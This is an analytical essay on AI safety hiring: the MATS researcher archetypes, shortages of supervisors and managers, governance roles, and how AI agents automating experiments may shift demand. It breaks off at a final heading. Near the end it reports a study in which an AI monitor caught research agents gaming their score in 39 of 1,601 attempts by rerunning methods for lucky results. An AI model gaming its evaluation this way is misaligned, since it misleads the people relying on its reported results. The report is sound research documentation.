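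Most AI safety organizations were interested in iterators, and nearly all expected to benefit from amplifiers as they grew. Iterators were fairly easy to develop. A program could give somebody with proven technical ability a problem and a supportive community, and get an "arguably useful researcher" relatively quickly. Connectors were harder to develop because a program would have to secure time from many experts, often in communities that newcomers cannot easily enter, with few results to show along the way.

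yams and colleagues judged neglectedness within the field by whether employers could get the people they wanted. Because demand for iterators was high, they concluded that the field was not paying enough attention to developing them. This does not quite follow. Demand can also run ahead of supply when teams get more money and expand faster than any training program could respond, even if programs are working hard.

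The change of measure also explains why connectors look neglected in the general market, where hardly anyone knows how to train them, but seem to be in surplus within AI safety, where many people want to become one. These findings are compatible because many people can want to become connectors without anybody training them well.

### If amplifiers are plentiful, why couldn't employers find enough?

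yams and colleagues saw a good supply of amplifiers outside AI safety, yet they also wrote that too few were arriving from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving up into management, to meet demand. They proposed either more outreach to professionals elsewhere or more investment in the soft skills of people already interested in AI safety. Which of these would work depends on the cause of the shortage.

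One possible cause is that capable managers do not know about the jobs or do not want them. Outreach would help with that. In January 2026, more than a year and a half after the report, 80,000 Hours wrote that operations and management roles were neglected despite their impact, and that supporting other people's work may seem less exciting than working on the problem directly. It also called for more mid-career professionals and experienced managers.

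Another possible cause is that the outside supply was never as large as yams and colleagues suggested. They argued mostly that soft skills are more abundant in the general population than among AI safety professionals. But their definition of an amplifier also requires enough technical ability to be useful as a researcher, which most competent managers lack. The pool shrinks quickly when an employer wants one person with a research or engineering background, management skill and enthusiasm for a particular agenda, as Anthropic did for its hard-to-fill post. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* offers some support from outside the interviews, finding that employers often combine research skills with others, including management.

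This second explanation seems to account for more of the shortage. MATS had plenty of applicants for its operations jobs, which need less technical depth, so the shortage was of managers who could also follow the research, not of people willing to do support work. Outreach to engineering managers and former researchers would probably find more of these managers than outreach to managers in general.

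yams and colleagues suggested a further obstacle. They thought that familiarity with the culture of AI safety might be somewhat anticorrelated with soft skills, so that people who fit in easily would be less likely to manage well. They offered no data for this, and it is hard to separate from the fact that the field recruits mainly for technical ability.

Organizations can also promote their own staff. yams said in a comment that many do, especially when someone has been in an associate position for more than a year and has the right skills. A promoted researcher already understands the work, so technical depth isn't a problem. But the promotion takes an iterator away from experiments, and most of these organizations were looking for iterators too.

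### Were there too many aspiring connectors?

yams and colleagues concluded that the field was "potentially attracting an excess of inexperienced Connectors" who might not be ready to refine their ideas or lead others in the job and funding market of the time. They based this on the small number of organizations that wanted to hire connectors and the apparently large number of aspiring ones who applied to MATS and similar programs.

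The evidence about demand is fairly good. Employers had different reasons to pass over connectors: labs wanted people to clear a backlog, small organizations already had a founder's ideas, and growing ones wanted managers. When asked whether their organization could use another "big ideas" guy, one interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people "don't actually have very good ideas". Interviewees tended to think better of connectors with more experience, but even a famous connector might suit an organization badly if its leaders did not accept that person's ideas.

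The evidence about supply is much weaker. yams and colleagues did not say how many applicants they regarded as aspiring connectors, what share of all applicants these were, or whether that share was rising. In a comment on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS described that winter's cohort as its "most empirical research dominated" so far. But this describes only the people MATS admitted, and a mostly empirical cohort could mean either that MATS rejected many aspiring connectors or that few applied.

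It is also unclear how MATS could have counted connectors, since by its own account recognizing one usually takes weeks of conversation with experts. An application can show that somebody has proposed a new agenda, but not whether that person would become a connector or, after six months of running experiments, a good iterator. Some applicants may write about big ideas because they have no experimental results to describe.

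The word "inexperienced" is also a problem. Connectors take so long to produce useful work that a future founder with two years of unfinished ideas could look exactly like one of the "idea guys".

Most organizations said they would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas, but few wanted to employ a connector during the years of reading and argument it takes to build such a record. Existing employers' lack of interest is also an uncertain guide to what the field needs, since connectors often start their own organizations.

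## Does a higher rank mean more hires or a more valuable hire?

A team leader who says "we lack iterators" may mean that the team plans to hire more iterators than any other kind of researcher. The leader may instead mean that one more iterator would help the team more than one more researcher of any other kind. Or the leader may mean that the post is hard to fill, for example if the team has advertised for an iterator since March and turned down everyone who applied.

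An organization may need many hires of one type but gain more from a single hire of another. A small hospital employs far more nurses than anesthetists, but if its only anesthetist resigns, surgery stops, and hiring ten more nurses will not restart it. How long it would take to replace the anesthetist is a third question.

yams and colleagues explained the ">" in their table as "are prioritized over", which fits all of these. Their wording elsewhere doesn't settle it. Lab interviewees were "most excited to hire" experienced iterators, and organizations near 20 people had a "strong need" for amplifiers, which both sound like the value of the next hire. But the advice that MATS drew for itself, to weight its cohorts toward iterators, is about numbers. Difficulty can't explain the line for independent research, because the funders had plenty of talented applicants.

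### The figures in the comments

yams gave some numbers when readers questioned the ranking on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MATS also posted the report. According to yams, a common request was for some 50 extra iterators, 10 amplifiers who would manage them, and one or two connectors. About four in five of those hires would be iterators and one in six would be amplifiers. The amplifiers are there to manage the iterators, so this is a request for a package. It does not reveal whom the employer would pick if there were money for only one person.

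The request is oddly large. The largest safety nonprofits in the 2024 scheme had 30 people, so hiring another 61 or 62 would triple their size. Some interviewees may have worked at labs, and others may have been describing what they wanted for the whole field. Since yams was paraphrasing several people, the proportions are probably more reliable than the totals.

The proportions do agree with yams's estimate for new safety teams inside an existing organization, which is 1 or 2 amplifiers as managers and 5 to 10 iterators per team. Many organizations also promote managers from within, so they need fewer amplifiers from outside.

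yams valued managers separately. One manager makes room for 5 to 10 additional iterators, and yams gave the manager credit for about half of what the team produces, so a manager is "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. Two conditions apply: the organization could not have taken on those iterators without the manager, and it can find them once the manager arrives.

Giving the manager half the credit is reasonable, and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint product, gives the same split. It credits each person with what the team gains when they join, averaged over every order in which the manager and the iterators could join. Suppose there are eight iterators and none of them produces anything without a manager. On average, four have already joined when the manager does, so the manager gets credit for four people's work. Each iterator joins after the manager half the time, so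 each gets credit for half of one person's work.

On this accounting, the manager counts for eight times as much as an iterator, not four. The yams figure of 2.5 to 5 employees makes the gap look smaller because it compares the manager's share of the credit with an employee's full output. But the assumption that unmanaged iterators produce nothing is extreme, and the gap shrinks if they can do useful work alone.

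These ratios make it hard to read the whole table as a ranking of headcount. If an organization grows from 15 people to 25 with one manager for every 5 to 10 iterators, its ten hires would include one or two managers and eight or nine iterators. Yet yams and colleagues rank amplifiers above iterators for organizations of this kind, so that ranking must be about value or difficulty. The ranking for labs, which has iterators first, could be about headcount. A lab team and a growing nonprofit could therefore be hiring in the same proportions and still appear in the table with opposite preferences.

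### Fifty iterators and seven supervisors

Suppose a nonprofit has four supervisors, and each can guide eight iterators. A ninth would get too little help to contribute anything. Nobody leaves, and money is not a constraint. The organization already has 32 iterators, so every supervisor is fully occupied, but the director wants 50.

That takes 18 more iterators. Fifty iterators at eight per supervisor need 6.25 supervisors, so the organization must have seven, which is three more than it has. If MATS asked the director how many people of each kind the organization wanted, iterators would win by 18 to 3. But an iterator who started tomorrow would have nobody to guide them, while a new supervisor would open eight places. The best order of hiring looks like this:

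| Supervisors | Places for iterators | Iterators | Next useful hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 32 | Supervisor |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | Iterator, until there are 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | Supervisor |
| 6 | 48 | 40 | Iterator, until there are 48 |
| 6 | 48 | 48 | Supervisor |
| 7 | 56 | 48 | Iterator, until there are 50 |

The director's answer to "whom do you need most?" would change five times before the team reached 50 iterators, even though the hiring plan stayed the same. An interviewer who called just after a supervisor joined would record a shortage of iterators. With perhaps six interviews per type of employer, a few coincidences of timing like this could reverse a ranking in the table.

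Promotion can completely hide the shortage of supervisors. If the director promotes three of the 32 iterators, the organization has the seven supervisors it needs but only 29 iterators, so it advertises for 21 more. Anyone counting vacancies would see demand for iterators and none for supervisors, even though the organization had been limited by its shortage of supervisors.

The example also depends on how experienced the iterators are. If they needed half as much guidance, four supervisors could manage 64 of them, and the director could reach 50 without hiring a supervisor. This may be part of why labs asked for experienced iterators, who can design the next experiment without help and so need less of a senior colleague's time.

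A supervisor in this sense is not always an amplifier, because part of the work is judging research, which a connector or a senior iterator might do better. The organization could also leave the judging to its existing supervisors and hire an amplifier to take over planning and personnel matters, so that each supervisor has time for more people. The better choice depends on how the supervisors currently spend their time.

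MATS could have distinguished between these meanings by asking employers how many people of each type they would hire over the next year, which type they would choose if they could hire only one person, and how long their last vacancy of each type stayed open.

### Anthropic's missing managers

The difference between headcount and value matters most for the objection from Anthropic's interpretability team, which in April 2024 called managers the most important role it was hiring for. yams replied that this did not conflict with the report.

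If the line for labs is about headcount, yams is right. Olah and colleagues expected the team to keep growing substantially into 2025. Anthropic sought two managers for the same team in an undated advertisement, *Research Manager, Interpretability*. By yams's estimate, two managers would make room for 10 to 20 iterators, and the team hired 10 people in all of 2023. The team could easily need the managers first but want far more iterators overall, including the research engineers yams thought the report undervalued.

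If the line is about the value of the next hire, the comment contradicts it, at least for this team. "Prioritized over" suggests that reading, and calling a role the most important one is about as clear a way to prioritize it as any. yams can defend the line for labs by treating it as headcount, but the line for growing organizations makes no sense if it is about headcount. yams would have done better to concede that ">" does not have one meaning throughout the table.

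Managers again ranked first for hiring difficulty, since the team had struggled to fill the post. yams predicted that if a lack of managers seriously held Anthropic back, the company would make the job less demanding, as Google DeepMind had by separating people managers from research leads. Anthropic had already gone some way toward this in its advertisement for a team manager. The three subteams needed leadership in engineering, research, project management and people management, which the company thought too much for one person in a larger team. It therefore paired each manager with a technical lead, and the manager was not mainly responsible for the research direction. Candidates needed at least two years of management experience, while a year of technical work was only an advantage.

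By January 2026 the most wanted hire had changed. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company told prospective managers that the team had no open management posts but was actively hiring research engineers and research scientists. This fits the worked example if the team had found its managers and now had places to fill. Or the team may have promoted its own researchers, or decided that it could run with fewer managers.

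The requirements had not loosened. Anthropic now wanted at least two to five years of management experience, a record of leading highly technical teams, and a background in machine learning or a related field. This is only weak evidence against yams's prediction, because a company with no vacancy can describe its ideal candidate without needing to find one.

### Does the hundredth iterator add much?

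The value of another iterator also depends on how many people already work on the same agenda. One reader argued that employers' needs are therefore a limited guide to impact. If 100 people already do interpretability research, the reader expected them to be doing most of the easy and valuable projects, so each new person, especially an iterator, would achieve less. The reader thought adding people might still be worthwhile if advanced AI is coming soon and the field needs usable research fast.

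yams agreed that more of the same talent brings diminishing returns, but thought the field was a long way from feeling them. Interviewees worked on many different agendas, and yams estimated that each could probably absorb more than 100 iterators. yams would raise the reader's figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude, which literally means at least 10,000 people. To explain how so many could be useful, yams cited a remark attributed to the physicist Paul Dirac, that just after relativity second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. In a young field with competing ideas and few settled methods, plenty of routine experimental work still needs doing.

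Interpretability certainly had a backlog. In the same update as the hiring notice, Olah and colleagues described a possible improvement to dictionary learning, a method for breaking a model's activations into features that people can interpret. The usual version uses only the model's activations, while the new one would also account for how much each feature affects the model's output. The team had tried it briefly on a very small model and found the features about as good as the usual ones, but did not consider this conclusive. It expected to set the idea aside for perhaps a few months and suggested that someone outside the team might like to investigate it. The reader's 100 people would have been twice the number of full-time jobs in the subfield worldwide, which was about 50.

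But a backlog doesn't show that all the work in it is equally worth doing. A sensible team runs its most promising experiments first, so the hundredth iterator gets a project that the other 99 passed over. In young fields, results do sometimes keep raising new questions as good as the old ones, and yams's case depends on how long that lasts. Neither yams nor the reader had data on this. The 2024 backlog is a fair argument for doubling the subfield, but not for 10,000 people.

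yams's estimate also came with a condition. Each agenda could absorb its 100 iterators "if not for managerial bottlenecks" and, to a lesser extent, shortages of money. At one manager for every 5 to 10 iterators, 100 iterators need 10 to 20 managers. Anthropic's team, with 17 people, was already having trouble finding its next few. An agenda would therefore probably run out of managers well before it ran out of experiments, and the more experiments there are, the more each extra manager is worth.

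yams's guess that a mixed team of seven would get more done than thirty iterators has a similar implication. Both groups contain at least five iterators, so the comparison is between adding 25 more iterators and adding one amplifier and one connector. If yams is right that the second option wins, returns to iterators on their own fall off quickly, long before the hundredth.

yams suggested taking the priority on iterators as advice "for at least a few months", not for all time. That is long enough to guide an employer with an open post. It is too short for a student deciding what to become, or for a program recruiting iterators from other fields, who by MATS's own estimate can need six months or more of training before they are ready.

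## What did employers say in the interviews of late 2025?

In his interviews, Teichman found that technical employers still strongly preferred iterators, and that demand for amplifiers was growing, especially in governance and policy. In 2024, employers had wanted amplifiers mainly to run teams that had outgrown their founder. By late 2025, they also wanted amplifiers to manage projects shared between organizations and to turn technical findings into policy. More than half of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

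Teichman did not break these preferences down by organization size, so it is unclear whether a nonprofit of 20 people still ranked amplifiers first. He gave most weight to technical organizations' shortage of senior people who could supervise others.

### Why doesn't more money solve the problem?

Many talented junior researchers want to enter AI safety, and some organizations have the money to hire them. But a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors well, and an organization that grows too fast overwhelms its senior researchers.

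Organizations in this position hire people who need little guidance, usually experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute right away. Teichman calls this "hyper-selectivity".

A bad hire also does more harm when supervisors are scarce. If a supervisor has time to guide eight people and one recruit turns out to need as much attention as three, the team has room for two fewer researchers, on top of the salary it pays the recruit.

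The employers Teichman interviewed put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in strong praise from a colleague whose standards they know. They trust both more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This is understandable, since a paper with four authors does not show who had the idea or how often a supervisor had to rescue the project, while someone who worked beside the candidate for three months knows both. Fellowships matter to employers partly because they give candidates colleagues who can describe their work first-hand.

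Each employer is acting sensibly, but together they may be prolonging the shortage. If every organization hires only people who can already work alone, few juniors get the guidance that would make them independent, and the field gains few new supervisors. Fellowships help, but they take scarce mentors' time away from junior colleagues. MATS (2026) announced a move to three fellowships a year, which will probably take up more of that time.

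Some larger, well-established organizations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring, so training more supervisors would not help them.

### Did other employers report the same shortage?

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers, who struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Their organizations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of big technology companies. Because so few people have years of experience in AI safety, the managers would accept a strong record on similar projects in another field, or sometimes just a few impressive projects.

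Job advertisements also lean toward senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organizations were advertising on 17 June 2026. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, and 6%, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The second figure may be too low, because a job counted as open to beginners only if its title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. Jobs that met neither condition were left out, even if the employer would have hired a beginner.

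*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes less demanding requirements, based on a larger survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd sent to leading figures in the field. Several respondents said that someone who was talented, or had spent one to three years building a relevant skill, could learn enough about AI to get hired from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. Barnes told readers that they did not need ten years of experience.

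This seems to contradict Teichman, but the respondents made an exception for technical AI research, where Teichman found the supervision problem. An organization can hire a communications officer with two years' experience without using any of its senior researchers' time. The shortage may therefore be severe in technical research and mild in some other kinds of work.

### Why don't the archetypes show this shortage?

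An employer who reports a need for "an iterator" leaves out how much supervision that person can need, which decides whom the employer hires. Suppose two iterators are equally fast. One has just finished a fellowship, runs the experiments her mentor suggests, and needs to talk to someone whenever a result is confusing. The other has done this work for five years and decides for himself whether a confusing result is a bug or a discovery. A team whose supervisors are fully occupied could hire him but not her, and a year later he may be guiding three juniors.

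yams and colleagues divided only iterators by experience, not connectors or amplifiers, and they did not treat the ability to supervise as a separate need, although a supervisor can come from any archetype.

Leaving out seniority also makes Teichman's findings look inconsistent. He says that employers prefer iterators, but also that they must hire people who can set research agendas, which is what connectors do. Employers may want people who can plan their own projects within an existing agenda, or different interviewees may have wanted different things. Without counts it's impossible to tell, but the first explanation fits better with how little time these employers' senior staff had to spare.

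Seniority in this sense is a matter of judgment rather than age or years of work. In 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a review of management and operations careers, one expert said they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy.

### Research and implementation at frontier labs

Teichman found two kinds of technical safety job at frontier labs. Researchers explore and test new ideas about safety. Implementation staff put those ideas into the systems that the labs' customers use.

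Implementation is hard because the team has to reduce a model's harmful answers without damaging its coding, accuracy or ability to follow instructions. Suppose researchers find a way of training a chat model to refuse dangerous requests. The company can't use it if the model also starts refusing a nurse's question about safe doses, or writes worse code.

Teichman's conclusion that people cannot study this work outside frontier labs is slightly too strong. Outsiders can take a model whose weights are public, train it to be safer, and measure what else gets worse, but they can't reproduce the full set of demands on a commercial model or the code that the company has built around it.

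Implementation jobs require senior software engineering skills, which typically take years in industry to build. Labs fill these jobs largely from their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. Fellows from programs such as MATS therefore have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they have a specialty such as evaluating language models or show strong commitment to the lab's safety mission.

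A lab that needs more people for both kinds of work may therefore be open to outsiders for only one of them. Counting all its technical safety jobs, including those for iterators, would overstate the openings for fellows who have just finished a training program.

Fellows could close part of the gap. Employers told Teichman that technical candidates needed to navigate large codebases, understand existing infrastructure quickly, and write code suited to how long it will last. Code that 50 colleagues will use for three years needs more care than a script for one afternoon's experiment. Teichman suggested that programs give fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase, and have them submit changes for review, as engineers do at a company. This would teach good habits and probably help with research jobs too. Fellows still wouldn't learn a particular lab's systems, so internal candidates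 for implementation work would keep much of their advantage.

### What did governance employers miss?

In governance, employers most lacked people who understood policy and had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do, or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

Reading can fix some of this, but Teichman's interviewees thought much of the important knowledge was tacit. Someone who knows every step by which a bill becomes law may still not know that a particular committee will ignore a memo that arrives the week before a recess. People learn such things from mentors and internships.

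Governance staff also spend much of their time explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefings. They have to build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins, and keep going through frustrating procedures. Interviewees said these social skills separated successful candidates from people who struggled despite strong analytical ability.

Teichman recommended placing governance fellows in congressional offices, think tanks, government agencies, or efforts such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs. He considered this far more valuable than having them write policy papers on their own, because they would gain contacts as well as knowledge.

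In a reply to a reader, Teichman wrote that many of these jobs broadly fit the amplifier archetype but are "more nuanced". He gave the example of a person who can take a high-level idea and get a government to act on it. This person needs technical knowledge, though much less than an amplifier who manages researchers, and also needs knowledge of institutions, which is not part of the 2024 definition of an amplifier. A program that aimed to train "more amplifiers" could easily produce good research managers but no one who can do this government work.

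Barnes's survey supports Teichman's main point about governance. Employers said policy experience was among the hardest things to find, though one to three years of it was enough. They also struggled to find European citizens who knew about AI, and Mandarin speakers, neither of which is covered by any of the archetypes.

### Judging candidates

Employers trust people they know, so Teichman proposed that fellowships give employers better references. Employers learn little from ordinary academic recommendations because "every professor says their students are brilliant", according to one remark in his report. He suggested that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, execution speed, communication and independence.

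Such an evaluation, unlike a letter of praise, would let a team with no spare supervisors look for high marks on independence and accept average speed. A team with a patient senior researcher and a long list of experiments could look for high marks on speed and accept average independence. The archetypes leave out independence.

Getting honest scores is difficult. Mentors may score more generously once they know that a future employer will read the evaluations, and most want their fellows to find jobs. A mentor with three or four fellows also has few people to compare, and mentors may differ in what they mean by "good" or "outstanding". Teichman thought the evaluations would carry weight if they were calibrated and came from well-known AI safety researchers. Employers could check calibration by comparing a mentor's old scores with how those fellows turned out, but that would take several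 cohorts. Until then, they would probably trust the mentors they already knew, and fellows with less famous mentors would benefit less.

Employers disagreed about how long trials should last. Some wanted to watch candidates in realistic conditions for more than three months before deciding whether they could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials designed only to help them decide whom to hire. They expected to screen four to five times as many candidates this way, and accepted that the candidates would produce less research.

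The requests seem to concern different qualities. In four weeks, an employer can see whether someone writes usable code, communicates clearly and gets along with the team. Independence shows later, when a project stalls and the researcher has to decide what to do next without being told. A short trial could therefore be enough for an organization that mostly needs more people on a well-planned project, but not for one without spare supervisors.

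Only about three four-week trials fit into three months. To see four or five times as many people, as promised, an employer would have to take larger groups, supervise each person less, or be comparing the trials with something longer than a three-month fellowship. Short trials also favor people who can leave their normal lives for a month. A student can often do that over the summer, but a senior engineer with a job and a family usually can't, and senior people are the ones employers lack.

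MATS's extension phase already comes close to the longer option. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one, so getting one reveals little about a fellow. The extra months of work are much more informative, but extension fellows typically work from MATS's offices or other approved places, so an employer sees that work firsthand only if the mentor is on its staff.

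### Needs sorted by role

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the 2026 review of published material on hiring, sorts the field's needs by role and covers several kinds of work that Teichman's report barely discusses.

| Role | What the field lacks | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers who can guide juniors | Teichman's interviews and BlueDot's |
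| AI security | Information security experts, and programs that train them | A 2023 survey and job postings |
| Policy and governance | People with both technical and policy skills; experienced political operators | Mostly unpublished data, plus a 2023 post |
| Operations and field-building | Senior operators who know AI safety well | A few posts and unpublished interviews |
| Grantmaking | Enough grantmakers to assess the available projects | Accounts by grantmakers |
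| Leadership and founding | Probably leaders; less clearly founders | Anecdotes and inference |

The review projects that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If a supervisor can guide 5 to 10 people, employers would need at least 200 more supervisors to absorb them all. The real need is smaller, because employers will not hire every graduate and some graduates will already be able to work alone. But technical employers were already short of supervisors before these graduates arrived.

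Asking only about researchers would miss some of employers' needs. Nearly half of the frontier lab positions on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills. The review distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running programs. Organizations can usually hire finance staff from any industry, but program managers generally need to understand AI safety. Hiring senior people is also a problem in operations, where employers mostly find juniors who care about the mission or experienced people who don't.

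The review is weaker confirmation of Teichman's findings because it relies heavily on his report and on other material from Kidd and MATS. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, warned that using so few sources could bias the picture in ways that are hard to predict. She found almost no public information on what governance organizations need.

Evidence from outside MATS does point to a shortage of senior managers. 80,000 Hours cited two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which organizations had the most trouble hiring chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior managers of programs or people. Its own survey is probably the one Barnes reported, in which chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find. One nonprofit of about 40 people planned to double in size within a year, which suggests how quickly the need for managers can grow.

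Experienced managers from outside the field have trouble getting in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and consulting, who called the move their most complicated career transition. According to 80,000 Hours, employers often reject such applicants for knowing too little about AI safety, and instead find candidates through trusted referrals and conferences, which mid-career managers may have little time to attend. Relying on referrals protects an overworked team from bad hires, but it also excludes some people who could reduce its workload. Many organizations have responded by training and promoting early-career staff.

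### What has MATS said since?

To train people for these jobs, MATS opened a track for founders, generalists and field-builders (people who recruit, train and connect others in the field) in the cohort due to start on 28 September 2026. According to MATS's *Founding & Field-Building*, organizations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling", promising ideas outnumber the general managers who could champion them, and money is arriving faster than the field can use it.

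In 2024 MATS promised only to avoid screening out amplifiers. It now deliberately recruits many of the same people, and also accepts some whom its 2024 definition would exclude. One mentor in the new track, who offers projects in recruiting and in scaling a research team, asks for experience that doesn't require the ability to do research, such as helping a startup grow as an early employee, spending five years at a top consultancy, or running a fellowship.

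BlueDot's event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists* similarly calls generalists the field's biggest talent bottleneck. It cites analyses in which research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants while other jobs often attract only a few. Both organizations were recruiting an audience when they wrote this, and neither page gives interview counts. The two sources are also not fully independent, since Dewi Erwan of BlueDot is a mentor in the new MATS track.

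MATS again describes the bottleneck as "increasingly organizational" in *Find your fit in AI safety research*, which lists its tracks for winter 2027. Of the seven tracks, six are for research and one is for founding and field-building.

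## Is AI automation changing which archetype is scarce?

AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and carry out a task over many steps, now write code and run experiments. Those tasks fill much of an iterator's week. In late 2025 and early 2026, people in AI safety predicted how this would change hiring, but disagreed about who would gain.

| Forecast | Who made it | When it should come true |
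|---|---|---|
| Connectors become more valuable | Most of the technical organizations in Teichman's interviews, late 2025 | By late 2027 |
| Employers need fewer juniors to write code and run experiments | Organizations in the same interviews | Between late 2027 and late 2030 |
| Amplifiers become the most wanted archetype | Kidd, 4 January 2026 | By early 2027 or early 2028 |
| Labs want a mix of connector and iterator | Teichman, replying to a reader in 2026 | Already true |

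The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because connectors can become more valuable than they used to be without becoming the hire employers want most. On the same episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that iterators would make up the majority of future hiring needs, so he can't have meant that employers will hire more amplifiers than iterators. He probably meant that amplifiers, whom growing organizations already struggled to find, will become the hardest people to hire. He added that this depended on his predictions about AI progress, which might be slower or patchier than he expected.

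In his reply under the later MATS report, Teichman wrote that labs still want iterators but admit that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years. He said the labs were looking for "something more like a Connector/Iterator", or at least for iterators with extreme research taste.

### Why would cheaper experiments change whom employers need?

In a hypothetical team of ten, one person supplies enough good questions for 40 experiments a week, eight iterators run five experiments each, and one person can check and coordinate 40 results. If AI agents let each iterator run 15, the team could run 120 experiments a week, but it would still have only enough questions for 40 and time to check 40. To use the extra capacity, it would need two more people to supply questions and two more to check results. Or it could keep running 40 a week with three iterators instead of eight.

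The connector forecast assumes that research questions will run out first. Kidd gave a reason to expect this. He sees the field's main strategy as building AI systems that speed up safety research more than they speed up the rest of AI development. For that to work, he said, people must supply many directions for the AI systems to pursue. Some of the people Teichman spoke to similarly hoped that new agendas combined with automated research would speed up safety research.

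Kidd's forecast assumes that coordinating people is harder than running experiments. On this view, AI tools lower the technical skill needed to contribute, so a shortage of management, networking and other people skills limits the work instead. The argument depends on what organizations do when experiments become easier to run. Those that take on more people will need more managers, but a team that shrinks from ten to five will have less need for an amplifier.

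The mix that labs asked for makes sense if it is hard to check a result without knowing how someone produced it. An experienced iterator can tell when a surprising number comes from a bug and can think of the next question, which eases both of the team's shortages. Inexperienced iterators do neither reliably and mainly add capacity that agents have made plentiful.

### Do senior researchers gain more from AI tools?

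The people MATS interviewed thought AI automation was changing which archetype is scarce. They said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it, while junior engineers often accept the code and somebody has to rewrite it later. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard employers expect of people. But these are managers' impressions, and MATS did not measure anyone's output. A manager who already prefers senior staff may remember the juniors' bad code better.

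Kidd saw an advantage for young people too, because the tools are so new that someone who uses them every day can be better at them than an older colleague whose job never involved them. Teichman's interviewees and Kidd could both be right because they were talking about different skills. A recent graduate might run six agents at once and miss the same data error in all six, while a senior engineer runs one agent slowly and catches it.

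Employers will want to know which of these skills a candidate has. Kidd said that some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews, and that the field may be moving away from the timed coding puzzles that many employers have relied on. An interview that allows AI tests a candidate's judgment only if the interviewer watches which of the AI's suggestions the candidate rejects.

Agents also take up senior people's time, which was already scarce in late 2025. A supervisor who gives a well-defined task to an agent instead of a junior colleague may get the result sooner, but doing so adds to the shortage of future supervisors that selective hiring already causes.

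### Research with a score to improve

The strongest evidence that agents can do an iterator's work came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults in language models to fix, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score, posted the result to a shared forum and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior the method closed. It combined three to five tests and was zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them.

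The best methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults, including on a test that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas for seven of the faults. These researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

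The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its results, and revising ideas is most of what iterators do. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a direct contest. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid the researchers, and at that price agents do not have to be better than people to take over much of this work.

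One result counts against the simplest connector forecast, that anyone with ideas becomes more valuable. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. Ideas for training methods were not scarce, and the agents took most of theirs from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single published approach. The similar performance suggests that an agent working on a well-studied fault gains little from a researcher suggesting where to start. It does not show that human ideas are useless, since both sets of runs drew on the same survey of human work.

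Before the agents could start, people chose the ten faults, decided which behavior would count as each one, and picked the tests. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a test. Turning a worry into something an experiment can measure is the connector's job under the 2024 report's definition. Agents can't improve a score that nobody has devised, and Chen and colleagues named faults with no benchmark as a way automated research could fail.

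Someone also had to judge what the scores meant. Each method had to pass a check that it had not damaged the model's other abilities. All ten reported methods passed, yet the models' ability to follow instructions fell in every case, by about 10 to 12 points for five of the faults. The check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues noticed and reported this, which is the kind of care employers hope for from an experienced iterator. An AI monitor did some of the checking too, and caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

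Amplifiers played little part. The forum and a leaderboard let the five agents build on each other's results without a manager. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was a single run.

### Research without one

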